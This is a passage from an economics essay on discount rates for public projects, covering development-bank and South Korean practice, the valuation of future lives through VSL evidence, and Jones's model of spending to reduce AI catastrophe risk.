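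The Chinese estimate of time preference, 6 percent, looks low for such a fast-growing country. Even if δ is zero, it implies growth of only 6 percent when η is 1 and 3 percent when η is 2. The officials must have expected growth to slow, chosen a low η or used some other method.

Planners could reasonably have expected growth to slow. If they had forecast 8 percent growth for fifteen years and 3 percent for the next fifteen, the Ramsey rate with η at 1.5 would have started at 13 percent and then fallen to 5.5 percent. Consumption thirty years away would have received the same weight as under a constant rate of 9.25 percent, which is not far above the official rate of 8 percent. A country catching up with richer ones therefore has good reason to use lower rates for longer projects.

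### Scarce capital and foreign loans

Zhuang and colleagues found that developing countries generally used discount rates between 8 and 15 percent, compared with 3 to 7 percent in most developed ones. They suggested that public money might have a higher opportunity cost in a poor country because capital is scarcer, banks are worse at getting savings to the firms that could use them best, and foreign loans are harder to obtain. They also thought that developing countries had only recently begun to consider fairness between generations when choosing a rate.

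A government can combine these costs in a weighted average:

r = a·ρ + b·i + (1 − a − b)·f.

Here a is the share of a project's money that would otherwise have gone into private investment earning ρ before tax. A share b comes from people consuming less and saving more, who earn i after tax on their savings. The rest comes from foreign loans, and f is the cost of borrowing a little more abroad.

Zhuang and colleagues reproduce a discount rate calculation by the economists Harberger and Jenkins for Papua New Guinea, using data from 1988 and 1989. After inflation, households earned 7.8 percent on their savings and businesses 4.9 percent. Private investments earned between 9 and 16.5 percent before tax. Foreign lenders received about 9.5 percent, but each additional loan also made the country's other borrowing more expensive, so the full cost of borrowing more was 12.3 percent. The weighted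 average, which doesn't require a growth forecast, was 11.8 percent.

At the other extreme, a country might be able to borrow without limit at a fixed world interest rate. Its public projects would then displace little domestic consumption or investment, so it could discount them at the interest rate on its foreign loans. If that rate were 4 percent, a road that returned 5 percent would be worth building even in a country growing at 8 percent. Richer future citizens would repay the loan, so nobody would have to consume less while the country was still poor.

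The development banks used similar reasoning about capital but mostly ignored differences between countries. As of 2007, the World Bank had traditionally used a notional rate of 10 to 12 percent rather than a calculated one, although its staff could justify a different rate for a particular country. The Asian Development Bank normally accepted projects that returned at least 12 percent a year and rejected those that returned less than 10 percent. It accepted projects in between only if their unpriced benefits seemed likely to exceed their unpriced costs. The Inter-American Development Bank used 12 percent, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development used 10 percent.

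The Asian Development Bank applied a 12 percent discount rate to all its developing member countries. Its explanation, quoted in UNDP training slides, was that the opportunity cost of capital was too difficult to estimate separately for each one. A road in Vietnam, where incomes were growing quickly, therefore had to meet the same standard as a road on a Pacific island where incomes were barely growing.

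A transport note by the World Bank (2005) put the opportunity cost of capital at 10 to 12 percent and the time preference rate at about 5 percent. The lower rate might suit a project that used no capital, but the Bank was unlikely to fund such a project. The note used the same 5 percent for countries with very different prospects. If δ is 1 percent, a 5 percent rate implies growth of 4 percent when η is 1 and 2 percent when η is 2.

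The World Bank's 2016 guidance instead derives the rate from expected growth, so fast-growing countries discount more. If δ is zero and η is 2, a country that expects 3 percent growth should use a rate of 6 percent, and one that expects 8 percent growth should use 16 percent. The argument about richer descendants supports this practice. Zhuang and colleagues had already suggested that the banks reconsider using one rate everywhere.

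A high discount rate also helps a finance ministry turn down projects it cannot afford. But it is a poor way to ration money, because it favours early benefits over larger later ones. A ministry could instead require benefits to exceed costs by some margin. South Korea's official guidelines discussed a minimum benefit-cost ratio of 1.10 to 1.15, because public money was short and raising taxes distorts the economy. They kept the minimum at 1.0, partly because the country still seemed to need more infrastructure.

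### South Korea's falling discount rate

South Korea began systematically screening large public projects in 1999, after a financial crisis had made the government more careful with money. According to GI Hub's *Project Preparation in the Republic of Korea*, the rules covered projects costing at least 50 billion won. The budget authority supervised the process and a centre at the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government research institute, carried out the studies, so the ministries proposing roads and railways no longer judged them alone.

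*General Guidelines for Preliminary Feasibility Studies* (Ahn, Shim and colleagues, 2008) reports that earlier studies had used real discount rates of at least 10 percent. *사회적‧재무적 할인율 변경 및 KTDB 적용 가이드라인* (2018), a notice from LIMAC, the body that appraises local government projects, gives the dates of the later reductions. The last column of the table shows how these reductions would affect the appraisal of a road that costs 100 million won today and brings benefits of 8 million won at the end of each of the next thirty years.

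| From | Official discount rate | Present value of the road's benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1999 | at least 10% | at most 75 million won |
| 1999 | 7.5% | 94 million |
| 2004 | 6.5% | 104 million |
| 2008 | 5.5% | 116 million |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 130 million |

The same road fails a cost-benefit test at the first two rates and passes at the others. If δ and η are constant, a cut in the discount rate from 7.5 to 4.5 percent corresponds to a 3-percentage-point fall in expected growth when η is 1, or a 1.5-point fall when η is 2.

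Before KDI adopted the Ramsey rule, the first three editions of its guidelines based the discount rate on the shadow price of capital. In 2008, Ahn and colleagues used the Ramsey rule, partly because it needed fewer estimates than the previous method, and obtained 5.0 to 5.5 percent, which they treated as a lower limit. Government bond yields, adjusted for longer maturities, suggested 4 to 5 percent after inflation.

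They chose 5.5 percent, at the top of the Ramsey range, because their project analyses did not fully allow for risk, which could justify a higher rate, and because officials disliked sudden changes. KDI had earlier chosen 7.5 and then 6.5 percent, also to avoid too sharp a break with the past, although Ahn and colleagues thought a real rate of around 5 percent might have been appropriate ever since the 1990s. Part of the decline was therefore a slow correction of rates that had been too high, so the table is not a sound basis for inferring the slowdown in Korean growth.

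Expected growth still influenced the rates. Ahn and colleagues expected a low birth rate and an ageing population to reduce growth and saving, and they cited persistently low interest rates. LIMAC likewise attributed the reductions to the country's maturing economy and society. For dams and other water projects, KDI also lowered the rate from 5.5 to 4.5 percent after the first thirty years of operation, because uncertainty about growth makes a lower rate appropriate for the distant future.

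Song (2017), in *Revisiting Social Discount Rates for Public Investment*, observed that the official discount rate had been above government bond yields since 2000 and that the gap was widening. He recommended cutting the rate by at least one percentage point, and the finance ministry cut it by one percentage point in September 2017.

Song estimated a δ of about 2.3 percent and an η of 0.76 from Korean consumption and asset returns. He also reported that the time preference rate would fall to 1.2 percent in the early 2030s. That is hard to reconcile with those estimates, because under the Ramsey rule consumption would have to shrink by 1.4 percent a year. If consumption grew by 3 percent a year, his δ and η would give a rate of 4.6 percent, very close to the one the ministry chose.

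The government announced a further reform of project appraisal in March 2026. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *예타 제도 개편…지역 균형성 평가 가중치 높이고 사회·환경 영향도 고려* lists changes to which projects need a study and how much weight regional development receives, but none to the discount rate. In areas losing population, the economic analysis will count for five percentage points less. A project that looks bad at the official discount rate can therefore still go ahead for other reasons.

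### Whether the sacrifices paid off

Korea invested heavily while its people were poor, and their children became far richer. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the investment earned. Song estimates that in the early 1970s an additional unit of private capital raised yearly output by more than 16 percent of its cost. The figure for roads, railways and other public infrastructure was above 30 percent. After depreciation, private capital returned at least 13.5 percent. Infrastructure returned more than 24 percent even at the fastest rate of depreciation he considers.

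If Korean consumption per person was growing at 7 percent a year in 1970 and δ was 1 percent, private investment was worth the sacrifice for η up to about 1.8, and infrastructure was worth it for η up to 3.3. By the standard of total wellbeing, Koreans were therefore probably right to invest for their richer descendants, especially in infrastructure such as roads.

The estimates behind this conclusion are uncertain. Song assumes that a one percent increase in private capital raised output by the same fixed percentage every year from 1970 to 2013, and he assumes the same for infrastructure. He therefore inferred the high early returns from how little capital Korea had relative to its output, rather than observing them directly. The estimated effects on output are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

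Returns fell as Korea accumulated capital. Since 2005 private capital has earned about 3 percent a year after depreciation. That return justifies a sacrifice only if growth is below 2 percent when η is 1, or below 1 percent when η is 2. Infrastructure still earned 4.5 to 8.6 percent in 2013, so if Korea invested too much, it was more likely in factories and offices than in public works.

A country can invest heavily, earn high average returns, and still have many proposals for roads and railways that would waste its money. According to Asia Today's *‘예타’ 27년 만에 손질…SOC 기준 1000억으로 확대*, the screening process examined 1,064 proposals between 1999 and March 2026 and stopped 382 of them, which together would have cost 209 trillion won, 38 percent of the total.

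The crisis that led to the screening also showed that expected growth may not come on time. Korean income per person fell from $13,137 in 1996 to $8,085 in 1998. Much of this drop was due to the falling value of the won, but people did become poorer. Someone who refused to save in 1996 because they were sure Koreans would be richer two years later would have regretted it.

Official discount rates are also a poor guide to how much a country sacrifices for its future. They affect which public projects a government chooses, but households and companies do much of the saving for their own reasons. China's 8 percent rate didn't determine how much Chinese families saved, so we can't conclude from it that the country saved the right amount.

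### Catching up and growing at the frontier

None of these governments faced explosive growth. The highest rate in the survey was 15 percent, used by the Philippines, which was not growing especially fast. Even that rate is below the 21 percent that the Ramsey rule gives for 10 percent growth with an η of 2, and far below the 61 percent it gives for 30 percent growth.

The causes of growth also differ. Korea and China could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries already had, and their investments earned high returns partly because they started with so little capital. AI-driven growth would start in countries with plenty of capital, so we cannot infer from Korea's experience how much additional investment would earn there.

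A poor country that expects to catch up can also borrow from richer, slower-growing ones and consume some of its future wealth early, which the world as a whole cannot do.

Very fast growth would also make ordinary building projects hard to justify. The Korean guidelines spread the construction costs of an expressway over five years. At 8 percent growth, people are 1.5 times as rich when a five-year project opens, and with δ at 1 percent and η at 2, an extra unit of consumption has 43 percent of its initial value. At 30 percent growth, they are 4.5 times as rich and the value falls to about 5 percent, so most of the case against the road would come from the wait for it to open.

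This calculation treats a road's benefits as ordinary consumption, but the Korean guidelines count time saved and accidents avoided as well as cheaper driving. An hour saved, like the future headache cure, is no less valuable after growth if it still adds as much to people's wellbeing.

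## Why lives are not discounted like consumption

People who are already rich gain little from another thousand dollars, but they have as much reason as anyone to stay alive. Toby Ord therefore argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the growth term in the Ramsey rule, ηg, applies to money and things money can easily buy, but not to avoiding extinction, because richer people would if anything lose more from extinction. He drops the term, sets pure time preference at zero, and discounts only for the chance that some other catastrophe comes first.

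This does not require a special exemption for lives. The Ramsey rule gives almost the same answer with its growth term left in, provided we value future lives at what they will be worth to people at the time, as we did with the future headache cure.

### What a year of life is worth

Economists infer the value of life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes $10 million as typical for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years. That makes each remaining year worth $250,000, about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000.

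In the model, the value of a year of life, measured in consumption, is

u(c) / u′(c).

The top of this fraction is the wellbeing that the year brings, compared with being dead. Dividing by marginal utility converts it into consumption.

The negative numbers that the standard function produces when η is above 1 are no longer harmless, because one of the alternatives is now death. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and adds a constant, ū, to the utility of being alive:

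u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η).

Without ū, life would be worse than death at every income when η is above 1. The constant is also the ceiling that utility approaches as consumption grows.

Let today's consumption be 1 and η be 2. Utility is then ū − 1/c, marginal utility is 1/c², and a year of life is worth ūc² − c. For this to equal 6 today, ū must be 7. After twenty years of growth at 10 percent, c is 7.4, and a year of life is worth 375 times today's yearly consumption, up from 6 times. In dollars, its value rises from $240,000 to about $15 million.

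With the same numbers, utility reaches zero when c is 1/7, which implies, absurdly, that anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead. A single η cannot be right for both the very poor and the very rich. But the result about discounting doesn't depend on this utility function.

### How growth cancels out

A year of life saved t years from now is worth u(c(t))/u′(c(t)) units of consumption at that time. To express this in present consumption, we multiply by the discount factor R(t), which is e^(−δt) times the ratio of later to present marginal utility:

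e^(−δt) · [u′(c(t)) / u′(c(0))] · [u(c(t)) / u′(c(t))] = e^(−δt) · u(c(t)) / u′(c(0)).

The later marginal utility appears once on top and once below, so it cancels. A year of life today is worth u(c(0))/u′(c(0)). Dividing one by the other gives the weight of a later year of life relative to a present one:

e^(−δt) · u(c(t)) / u(c(0)).

Here, growth affects the weight only by changing how good it is to be alive. As long as future life is at least as good as life today, the weight cannot fall faster than δ. This is true for any utility function, including one that changes over time.

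In the example, pure time preference alone would give a year of life in twenty years a weight of 0.82. But the utility of that year rises 14 percent, from 6 to 6.86, because people will have more to enjoy. This raises the weight to 0.94, compared with 0.015 for a unit of consumption.

We can also see the cancellation in the growth rates. When consumption rises by one percent, the value of a year of life rises by

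η + 1/v percent,

where v is the value of the year divided by yearly consumption. Today v is 6, so the value of a year of life at first rises by 21.7 percent a year, slightly faster than the 21 percent discount rate. As people get richer, v becomes large and the growth rate approaches ηg, or 20 percent. What remains of the discount rate is then δ.

The table shows the same calculation for other values of η, with ū set each time so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today.

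| η | Value of a year of life after 20 years, in consumption (today = 1) | Weight of a unit of consumption | Weight of a year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 0.041 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 62 | 0.015 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 436 | 0.002 | 0.89 |

The weight of consumption varies by a factor of about 150 depending on η, while the weight of a year of life stays close to one. Someone very unsure about η should therefore be very unsure how much to leave to richer descendants, but can be fairly confident about how to weigh their lives.

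Ord's remark that richer people have more to lose is correct at every value in the table, but the extra loss is small when η is 2 or more. Most of the value of staying alive in 2046 would exist even at today's incomes.

If we made the headache mistake here and discounted today's price of a year of life like consumption, we would conclude that saving a year of life in 2046 is worth sacrificing only $3,600 today. The correct figure in the example is $225,000.

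### Evidence from wages and surveys

All this assumes that people's willingness to pay for safety rises roughly as the square of their consumption when η is 2. Most empirical estimates of how fast it rises are much lower.

They summarise the relationship with the income elasticity of VSL, ε, which is the percentage rise in VSL when income rises by one percent. If VSL grows at εg, the discount rate for lives is

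δ + (η − ε)g.

With ε at 1, growth of 10 percent and η at 2, the growth term would still remove most of the value of future lives. Lives would be discounted at 11 percent a year, so a year of life in 2046 would have a weight of only 0.11, and saving it would be worth a sacrifice of $27,000 today.

A large body of evidence suggests that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) is about one or less. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones, and the VSL can be estimated from the difference. If workers accept an additional 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for an extra $960 a year, their VSL is $9.6 million, the figure Viscusi and Masterman (2017) prefer for the United States. Their paper, *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, uses 953 estimates from 68 studies of wages in fourteen countries. After correcting for selective publication,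 they put the income elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7 in the United States and just above 1 elsewhere.

Surveys that ask people what they would pay give similar results. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found an average elasticity between 0.94 and 1.05, or between 0.65 and 0.80 once they controlled for other factors. It was about 1.0 in poorer countries and 0.55 in rich ones. This pattern weakens the case for the cancellation, because explosive growth would raise incomes well above those in the surveys. With an elasticity of 0.55, the discount rate for lives would be 15.5 percent.

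American regulators also use low elasticities. They typically assume that VSL rises by 0.4 to 0.6 percent when real income rises by one percent over time, according to *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011). Hammitt and Robinson consider such values well supported by research but nonsensical when applied to much poorer populations. In a country with a hundredth of American income, for example, an elasticity of 0.5 would reduce VSL only to a tenth of the American figure, or about $1 million, even though the average person there might consume $400 a year.

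At ordinary growth rates, using a low elasticity causes a limited error. With 2 percent growth, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a life in twenty years a weight of 0.45, while the model with ū at 7 gives 0.86, so the weight is too low by a factor of about two. With 10 percent growth, the same method gives 0.04 instead of 0.94, which is too low by a factor of 23. A government that kept using this rule of thumb, tolerable when growth was slow, would then ignore most future deaths.

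### Kaplow's puzzle

Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that evidence on η from financial choices conflicts with evidence on how VSL changes with income. Studies of financial choices often put η well above 1, which implies an equally high income elasticity of VSL. Yet the elasticity estimates he cites from labour and product markets are only 0.5 to 0.6, which is hard to reconcile even with an η below 1.

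The elasticity equals η + 1/v. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption (v = 6), an elasticity of 1 implies an η of 0.83, and an elasticity of 0.55 implies an η of 0.38. Hardly any of the evidence from taxes, saving or life satisfaction supports an η as low as 0.38.

Caring about bequests does not resolve the puzzle. *Valuing Mortality Risk in China* (Hammitt, Geng and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard assumptions that people prefer living to dying and gain more from extra money when alive than as a bequest. Under these assumptions, the advantage of staying alive grows with income. Since extra money also matters less to a richer person, VSL must still rise by at least about η percent for each percent rise in income.

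Suppose η is 2 and the elasticity is 1. People in 2046 will have 7.4 times our consumption and be willing to pay 7.4 times as much for a year of life, but an extra dollar will add only 1/55 as much to their wellbeing as it does to ours. A year of their life must then contain 7.4/55, or about a seventh, as much wellbeing as a year of ours. So someone who discounts lives at 11 percent on this basis is assuming that life gets much worse as people get richer. That is possible, perhaps because machines will take over everything that gives people a sense of purpose, but two elasticities from unrelated studies are weak evidence for it.

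If η is instead 0.83, the conflict and the 11 percent rate both disappear. The Ramsey rate for consumption falls from 21 percent to 9.3 percent, VSL initially rises at 10 percent a year, and lives again have a weight close to one. Low VSL elasticities are therefore better evidence against a high discount rate for consumption than for a high discount rate for lives.

### Comparing people and comparing decades

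The cancellation concerns a society that becomes richer over time, but many estimates of the elasticity compare people with different incomes in the same period. Viscusi and Masterman allow each study its own average VSL, so their elasticity comes from income differences among samples within a study. Someone who earns twice as much as her neighbour still shares the same hospitals, roads and ideas about acceptable risk, all of which may change when a whole country becomes twice as rich.

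Studies of change over time have found much higher elasticities. Costa and Kahn, in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, estimated the American VSL at ten-year intervals and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 with respect to national income per person. Deaths from accidents fell unusually fast in those decades. The estimates may understate the increase in VSL, because workers in the early years also received extra pay for the risk of injury, which the method can mistake for pay for the risk of death.

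Interviewers in Chengdu, China, asked people in 2005 and 2016 whether they would buy a painless treatment that would lower their risk of dying in the next year by 3 or 5 in 10,000. Among people who were willing to pay something, VSL rose about 25-fold, from $21,500 to $550,000, while median income rose less than fourfold. If income caused the whole increase in VSL, the income elasticity of VSL was about 2.5.

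Yet within each survey, richer respondents were not willing to pay noticeably more than poorer ones. *Building a Set of Internationally Comparable Value of Statistical Life Studies*, which surveyed Shanghai, Jiujiang and Nanning, found an income elasticity of only 0.2 to 0.25. So the elasticity can be low among people surveyed at the same time even if it is very high over time.

The exact figure of 2.5 is unreliable. Many things besides income changed in Chengdu, including the share of people with health insurance, which rose from 62 to 80 percent. The interviewers also started with very different prices, first offering the treatment for between 5 and 100 yuan in 2005 and between 300 and 5,000 yuan in 2016. People who don't know what a small reduction in risk is worth may take the offered price as a hint, which could explain part of the increase. The 2005 VSL was only about 15 times median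 income, less than people could expect to consume over the rest of their lives, so the starting estimate was probably too low.

The table shows what the estimates imply if δ is 1 percent, η is 2 and consumption grows by 10 percent a year.

| Evidence | Income elasticity of VSL | Discount rate for lives |
|---|---|---|
| American wages (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.5–0.7 | 14–16% |
| Wages in other countries (Viscusi and Masterman) | just above 1 | about 11% |
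| Surveys in affluent countries (Masterman and Viscusi) | about 0.55 | about 15.5% |
| American wages, 1940–1980 (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5–1.7 | 4–6% |
| Surveys in Chengdu, 2005–2016 (Hammitt and colleagues) | about 2.5 | about −4% |

Evidence on how VSL changes over time is more relevant, and it removes much of the conflict with an η between 1.5 and 2. But it comes from only two studies, each of a different place, and one has serious weaknesses. That is too little evidence to conclude that VSL will rise as the square of consumption in countries that are already rich.

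In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Philip Trammell avoids choosing an η by using interest rates to infer how fast marginal utility has fallen, since people who save compare the value of money now with its value later. Multiplying VSL by marginal utility gives the wellbeing that people expect from the rest of their lives. Using Costa and Kahn's figures, he finds that this expected wellbeing more than tripled for young American men between 1950 and 1980, even if they did not discount their future wellbeing at all. The increase is smaller if he assumes an elasticity of only 0.5, but still well above what he gets from consumption data and a logarithmic utility function.

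If this is right, growth has made being alive much more valuable, and a later life should count for more than a present one. The result is less clear for recent decades. When Trammell extends the calculation to 2024 with an official VSL of $13.7 million, the wellbeing expected from life falls after 1980 if δ is zero and rises if δ is 2 percent. He doubts the official figure is comparable with the earlier ones. He also lists other explanations for the long-run increase, such as people becoming more afraid of death or more aware of risks at work.

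Trammell favours his argument that new goods keep extra money valuable. He warns that VSL might therefore stop rising with income, or even fall, if future products raise the value of an extra dollar faster than the value of being alive. This would weaken the usual prediction that societies pay more for safety as they grow richer. But it would not reduce the weight of future lives relative to ours, because the same products would also lower the discount rate for consumption. For example, if these products kept marginal utility constant, consumption and lives would both be discounted at about δ.

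### Willingness to pay and wellbeing

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, so it depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want to live. Assuming an income elasticity of 1, Viscusi and Masterman calculate an average VSL of $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. The more reasonable explanation for this gap is that people in poor countries cannot afford to pay more. If the figures measured wellbeing, one life in a rich country would matter as much as sixty in a poor one.

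Adjusting for the value of money with an η of 2 gives an equally strange result in the opposite direction. Incomes in the two groups also differ by a factor of about sixty, so a dollar matters 3,600 times as much to the poorer person. Her life would then bring sixty times as much wellbeing as the richer person's. The 11 percent discount rate for future lives depends on the same combination of numbers. If η were 1, the two lives would count equally.

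Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) compared the VSL approach with methods that add up wellbeing directly, and found that VSL can rank ways of saving lives differently. When choosing between projects that would save people alive today, we could compare the years of life each would save and how good those years would be. There is no reason to use a different method just because the people live twenty years from now.

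This also makes the income elasticity much less important. To decide how much consumption to give up today for a year of life in 2046, we need to know what a year of life is worth to us now, how good life will be then compared with now, and δ. We don't need to predict what people in 2046 would pay for it. If their lives are only as good as ours, a year of life in 2046 is worth 0.82 × $240,000, or about $197,000 of present consumption.

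The choice between the two methods still matters when people who benefit in different years have very different incomes and everything is valued by what people would pay. A government could add up the unweighted amounts each generation would pay and discount them at the return on capital. If that return were 21 percent and VSL rose at 10 percent a year, it would discount lives at 11 percent. But this approach doesn't measure wellbeing, so the argument that extra money means less to the rich cannot support it. The argument about richer descendants depends on measuring wellbeing, so anyone who makes it should value lives in wellbeing too.

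Greaves describes prioritarians, who give a gain in wellbeing more weight when it goes to somebody badly off. This weight is additional to the effect of diminishing marginal utility. In the example, it would not bring back a heavy discount on richer people's lives, because a year of life in 2046 contains only 14 percent more wellbeing than a year today. If a prioritarian added up the square roots of yearly wellbeing, the later year would count for 7 percent more instead of 14 percent more, before applying δ. With δ included, its weight would be 0.88 instead of 0.94.

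The wellbeing case for discounting lives at a rate close to δ is therefore strong. But VSL estimates cast doubt on the assumption that future people will care fifty-five times less about money. With η at 2, somebody in 2046 who consumes $296,000 a year and has forty years left would pay about $60,000, a fifth of her yearly consumption, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Today's average American would pay about $1,000, or 2.4 percent. Even very safety-conscious people seem unlikely to pay a fifth of their yearly consumption, which suggests that η is probably lower than 2 at high incomes.

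### Disasters that mainly destroy wealth

Many disasters destroy property but kill few people. Preventing one gives people extra consumption, so the growth term applies to that part of the benefits.

Suppose a cyberattack in twenty years would destroy 5 trillion dollars' worth of consumption and kill 10,000 people who would each have lived for another forty years. The survivors will be 7.4 times as rich as people today, and the loss would be a small part of what they consume. With δ at 1 percent and η at 2, preventing the two kinds of harm is worth, in present consumption,

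- 5 trillion × 0.015 = 75 billion dollars for the wealth;
- 10,000 × 7.5 million = 75 billion dollars for the lives.

(Each life is worth less than the $9.6 million that forty years at $240,000 would suggest, because we still discount its later years at about 1 percent.)

If the attack happened today, the economic loss would be more than fifty times as important as the deaths. If it happened in twenty years, the two would be equally important. A project that would prevent the whole attack is worth up to $150 billion, but one that would protect only the wealth is worth half that, even though it would prevent $5 trillion of damage. Discounting everything at 21 percent would make the deaths almost irrelevant, and discounting everything at 1 percent would make us pay far too much to protect the property of rich people.

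Illness and injury should be treated like deaths because they make people's lives worse in ways that extra income may not repair. Their economic costs, such as lost wages, should be counted as losses of wealth.

The 21 percent rate applies to the lost wealth only if people remain rich afterwards. If a much larger disaster destroyed most of what growth had given them, we would have to compare their utility before and after, as with any large change. If people in 2046 fell back to today's consumption, their yearly utility would drop from 6.86 to 6, so they would lose about an eighth of the value of being alive. If they fell to a quarter of today's consumption, it would drop to 3, and they would lose more than half. Averting a collapse that left everyone that poor would be closer in value to saving their lives than to protecting a rich society's property.

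When a catastrophe would kill everyone, we should not count the lost consumption separately. The utility of each year of life already includes the value of what people would have consumed, so adding lost output would count the same loss twice.

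## AI catastrophe as a risk to people alive today

If consumption grew by 10 percent a year, it would double about every seven years. People would be 7.4 times as rich as now by the time a woman who is 30 today turned 50, and she could expect to live for decades more. So most of the rich people of 2046 would be people who are alive today and poorer. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, expect only 6.45 percent of living Americans to die of ordinary causes over ten years. They calculate that if the United States avoided a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80 percent of the American years of life saved would belong to people who were alive in 2025.

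The case against saving for richer people still applies when the richer people are our later selves. If η is 2, an extra unit of consumption does the 30-year-old about 55 times as much good now as it will when she is 50, so she would be foolish to go without now to have a little more then. Her reason is prudence, not fairness between generations. Safety spending also reduces her consumption in her poorer years, but it makes her more likely to live to have the richer ones.

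### Young and old at the same time

John Quiggin (2012), in *"Future generations" are already here*, argued against pure time preference on the grounds that generations overlap. If a government discounts wellbeing by 3 percent a year and generations are 25 years apart, it weights a 50-year-old's lifetime wellbeing about twice as heavily as her daughter's and four times as heavily as her newborn granddaughter's, although all three are alive. Quiggin considers this inconsistent with any form of utilitarianism that values everyone alive equally.

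A reader of Quiggin's post objected that much of the older woman's life is already over. If she has 25 years left and her daughter has 50, the daughter's remaining years count for about one and a half times as much as hers, even discounted at 3 percent. Both calculations are correct, because Quiggin compares whole lives from birth. But a catastrophe takes only the years people have left, so the reader's comparison is the relevant one here. Even a government with a strong pure time preference should regard today's young people as the main losers.

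Quiggin confirmed in the discussion below the post that he does not object to discounting for economic growth. His argument would remove only δ from the Ramsey rule, and δ matters little when growth is very fast.

Eden (2021), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, extends the idea to the whole discount rate. Suppose we want to move consumption from a 40-year-old in 2020 to a 40-year-old in 2080. We could give the money to a 20-year-old in 2020, who invests it until she is 40 and then hands it to someone who is 20 then, and so on until 2080. If people can borrow and save freely, each of them already saves as much as she wants to, so investing a little more for her own later use makes her neither better nor worse off. The value of the chain therefore depends on whether it is good to take money from older people and give it to younger ones.

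In an economy that grows steadily, Eden shows that

1 + r = (1 + ρ) · µ,

where r is the discount rate society should use and ρ is the market return. The number µ is how much a person must receive for the transfer to be worth taking one unit from somebody a year older. If µ is 1, society is content with how consumption is divided between ages, and it should discount at the market return.

Small gaps between the market return and the social discount rate have large implications. If the market return is 6 percent and the social discount rate is 1.5 percent, it would be worth taking a dollar from a 70-year-old to give 10 cents to a 20-year-old. Eden finds this hard to accept, though she allows that massive redistribution from old to young could be right. Her result assumes that people save the amount that is best for them, which many economists doubt.

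The implication reverses if the Ramsey rate is above the market return. Suppose an economy has grown by 10 percent a year for decades and the Ramsey rate is 21 percent, but savers earn only 10 percent. It would then be worth taking as much as $245 from a 20-year-old to give one dollar to a 70-year-old, because the 20-year-old would consume about 16 times as much. With δ at 1 percent and η at 2, people who earn 10 percent on their savings choose consumption that grows by 4.5 percent a year over their own lives, while each new generation starts out far richer than the last. Someone who opposes sacrificing for descendants because they will be richer should, for the same reason, support taxing the wealthy young to help the old.

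Safety spending also involves some redistribution between ages. If a catastrophe would happen in ten years, a 25-year-old who would otherwise live another 60 years stands to lose 50, while a 75-year-old with 12 years left stands to lose two. Under a tax that charged both the same amount, the older person would mostly be paying for the survival of the younger one, who may also be much richer by then. This is a reason to share the cost differently between ages, but it hardly affects whether the spending is worthwhile in total.

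### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones earlier studied how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for fast growth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes the development of AI as given and calculates how much a society should spend to make it safer, even if that society cares only about people already alive.

He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent and gave up about 4 percent of a year's output, mostly by limiting their own activity. Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

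In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest. After T years there is a single chance, p(x), that AI kills everyone, and this chance is lower if she has spent more. If she survives, she gets V, the wellbeing from the rest of her life. She chooses x to make

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) · β · V

as large as possible, where β is a discount factor based on 1 percent a year. At the best level of spending,

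u′(c) = −p′(x) · β · V.

The left side is the wellbeing she loses by consuming one unit less today. The right side is how much that unit lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of what she would lose. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, we can rewrite this as

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. The value of life is βV / (u′(c) · c), the value of the remaining years measured in years of present consumption. With consumption of $56,000 a year, a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones thinks effectiveness is plausibly at least 0.01, so with a risk of 1 percent the right side is at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

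The 21 percent discount rate does not enter this condition. The person gives up consumption today in return for years of life, so the only marginal utility in the condition is today's. Growth affects the condition only by raising V, which justifies spending more.

For his main estimates, Jones assumes that the risk over ten years is 1 percent without any spending, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part, a second year's output would remove half of what was left, and so on. In his calculations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

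The table shows how this changes when he varies one assumption at a time. The last column gives the cost for each death the spending would prevent on average, assuming annual output of $56,000 per person.

| Case | Share of output spent each year | Remaining risk | Cost per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 15.8% | 0.67% | $27 million |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | $42 million |
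| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | $16 million |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | $50 million |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | $54 million |
| Catastrophe after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | $21 million |
| Catastrophe after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | $30 million |
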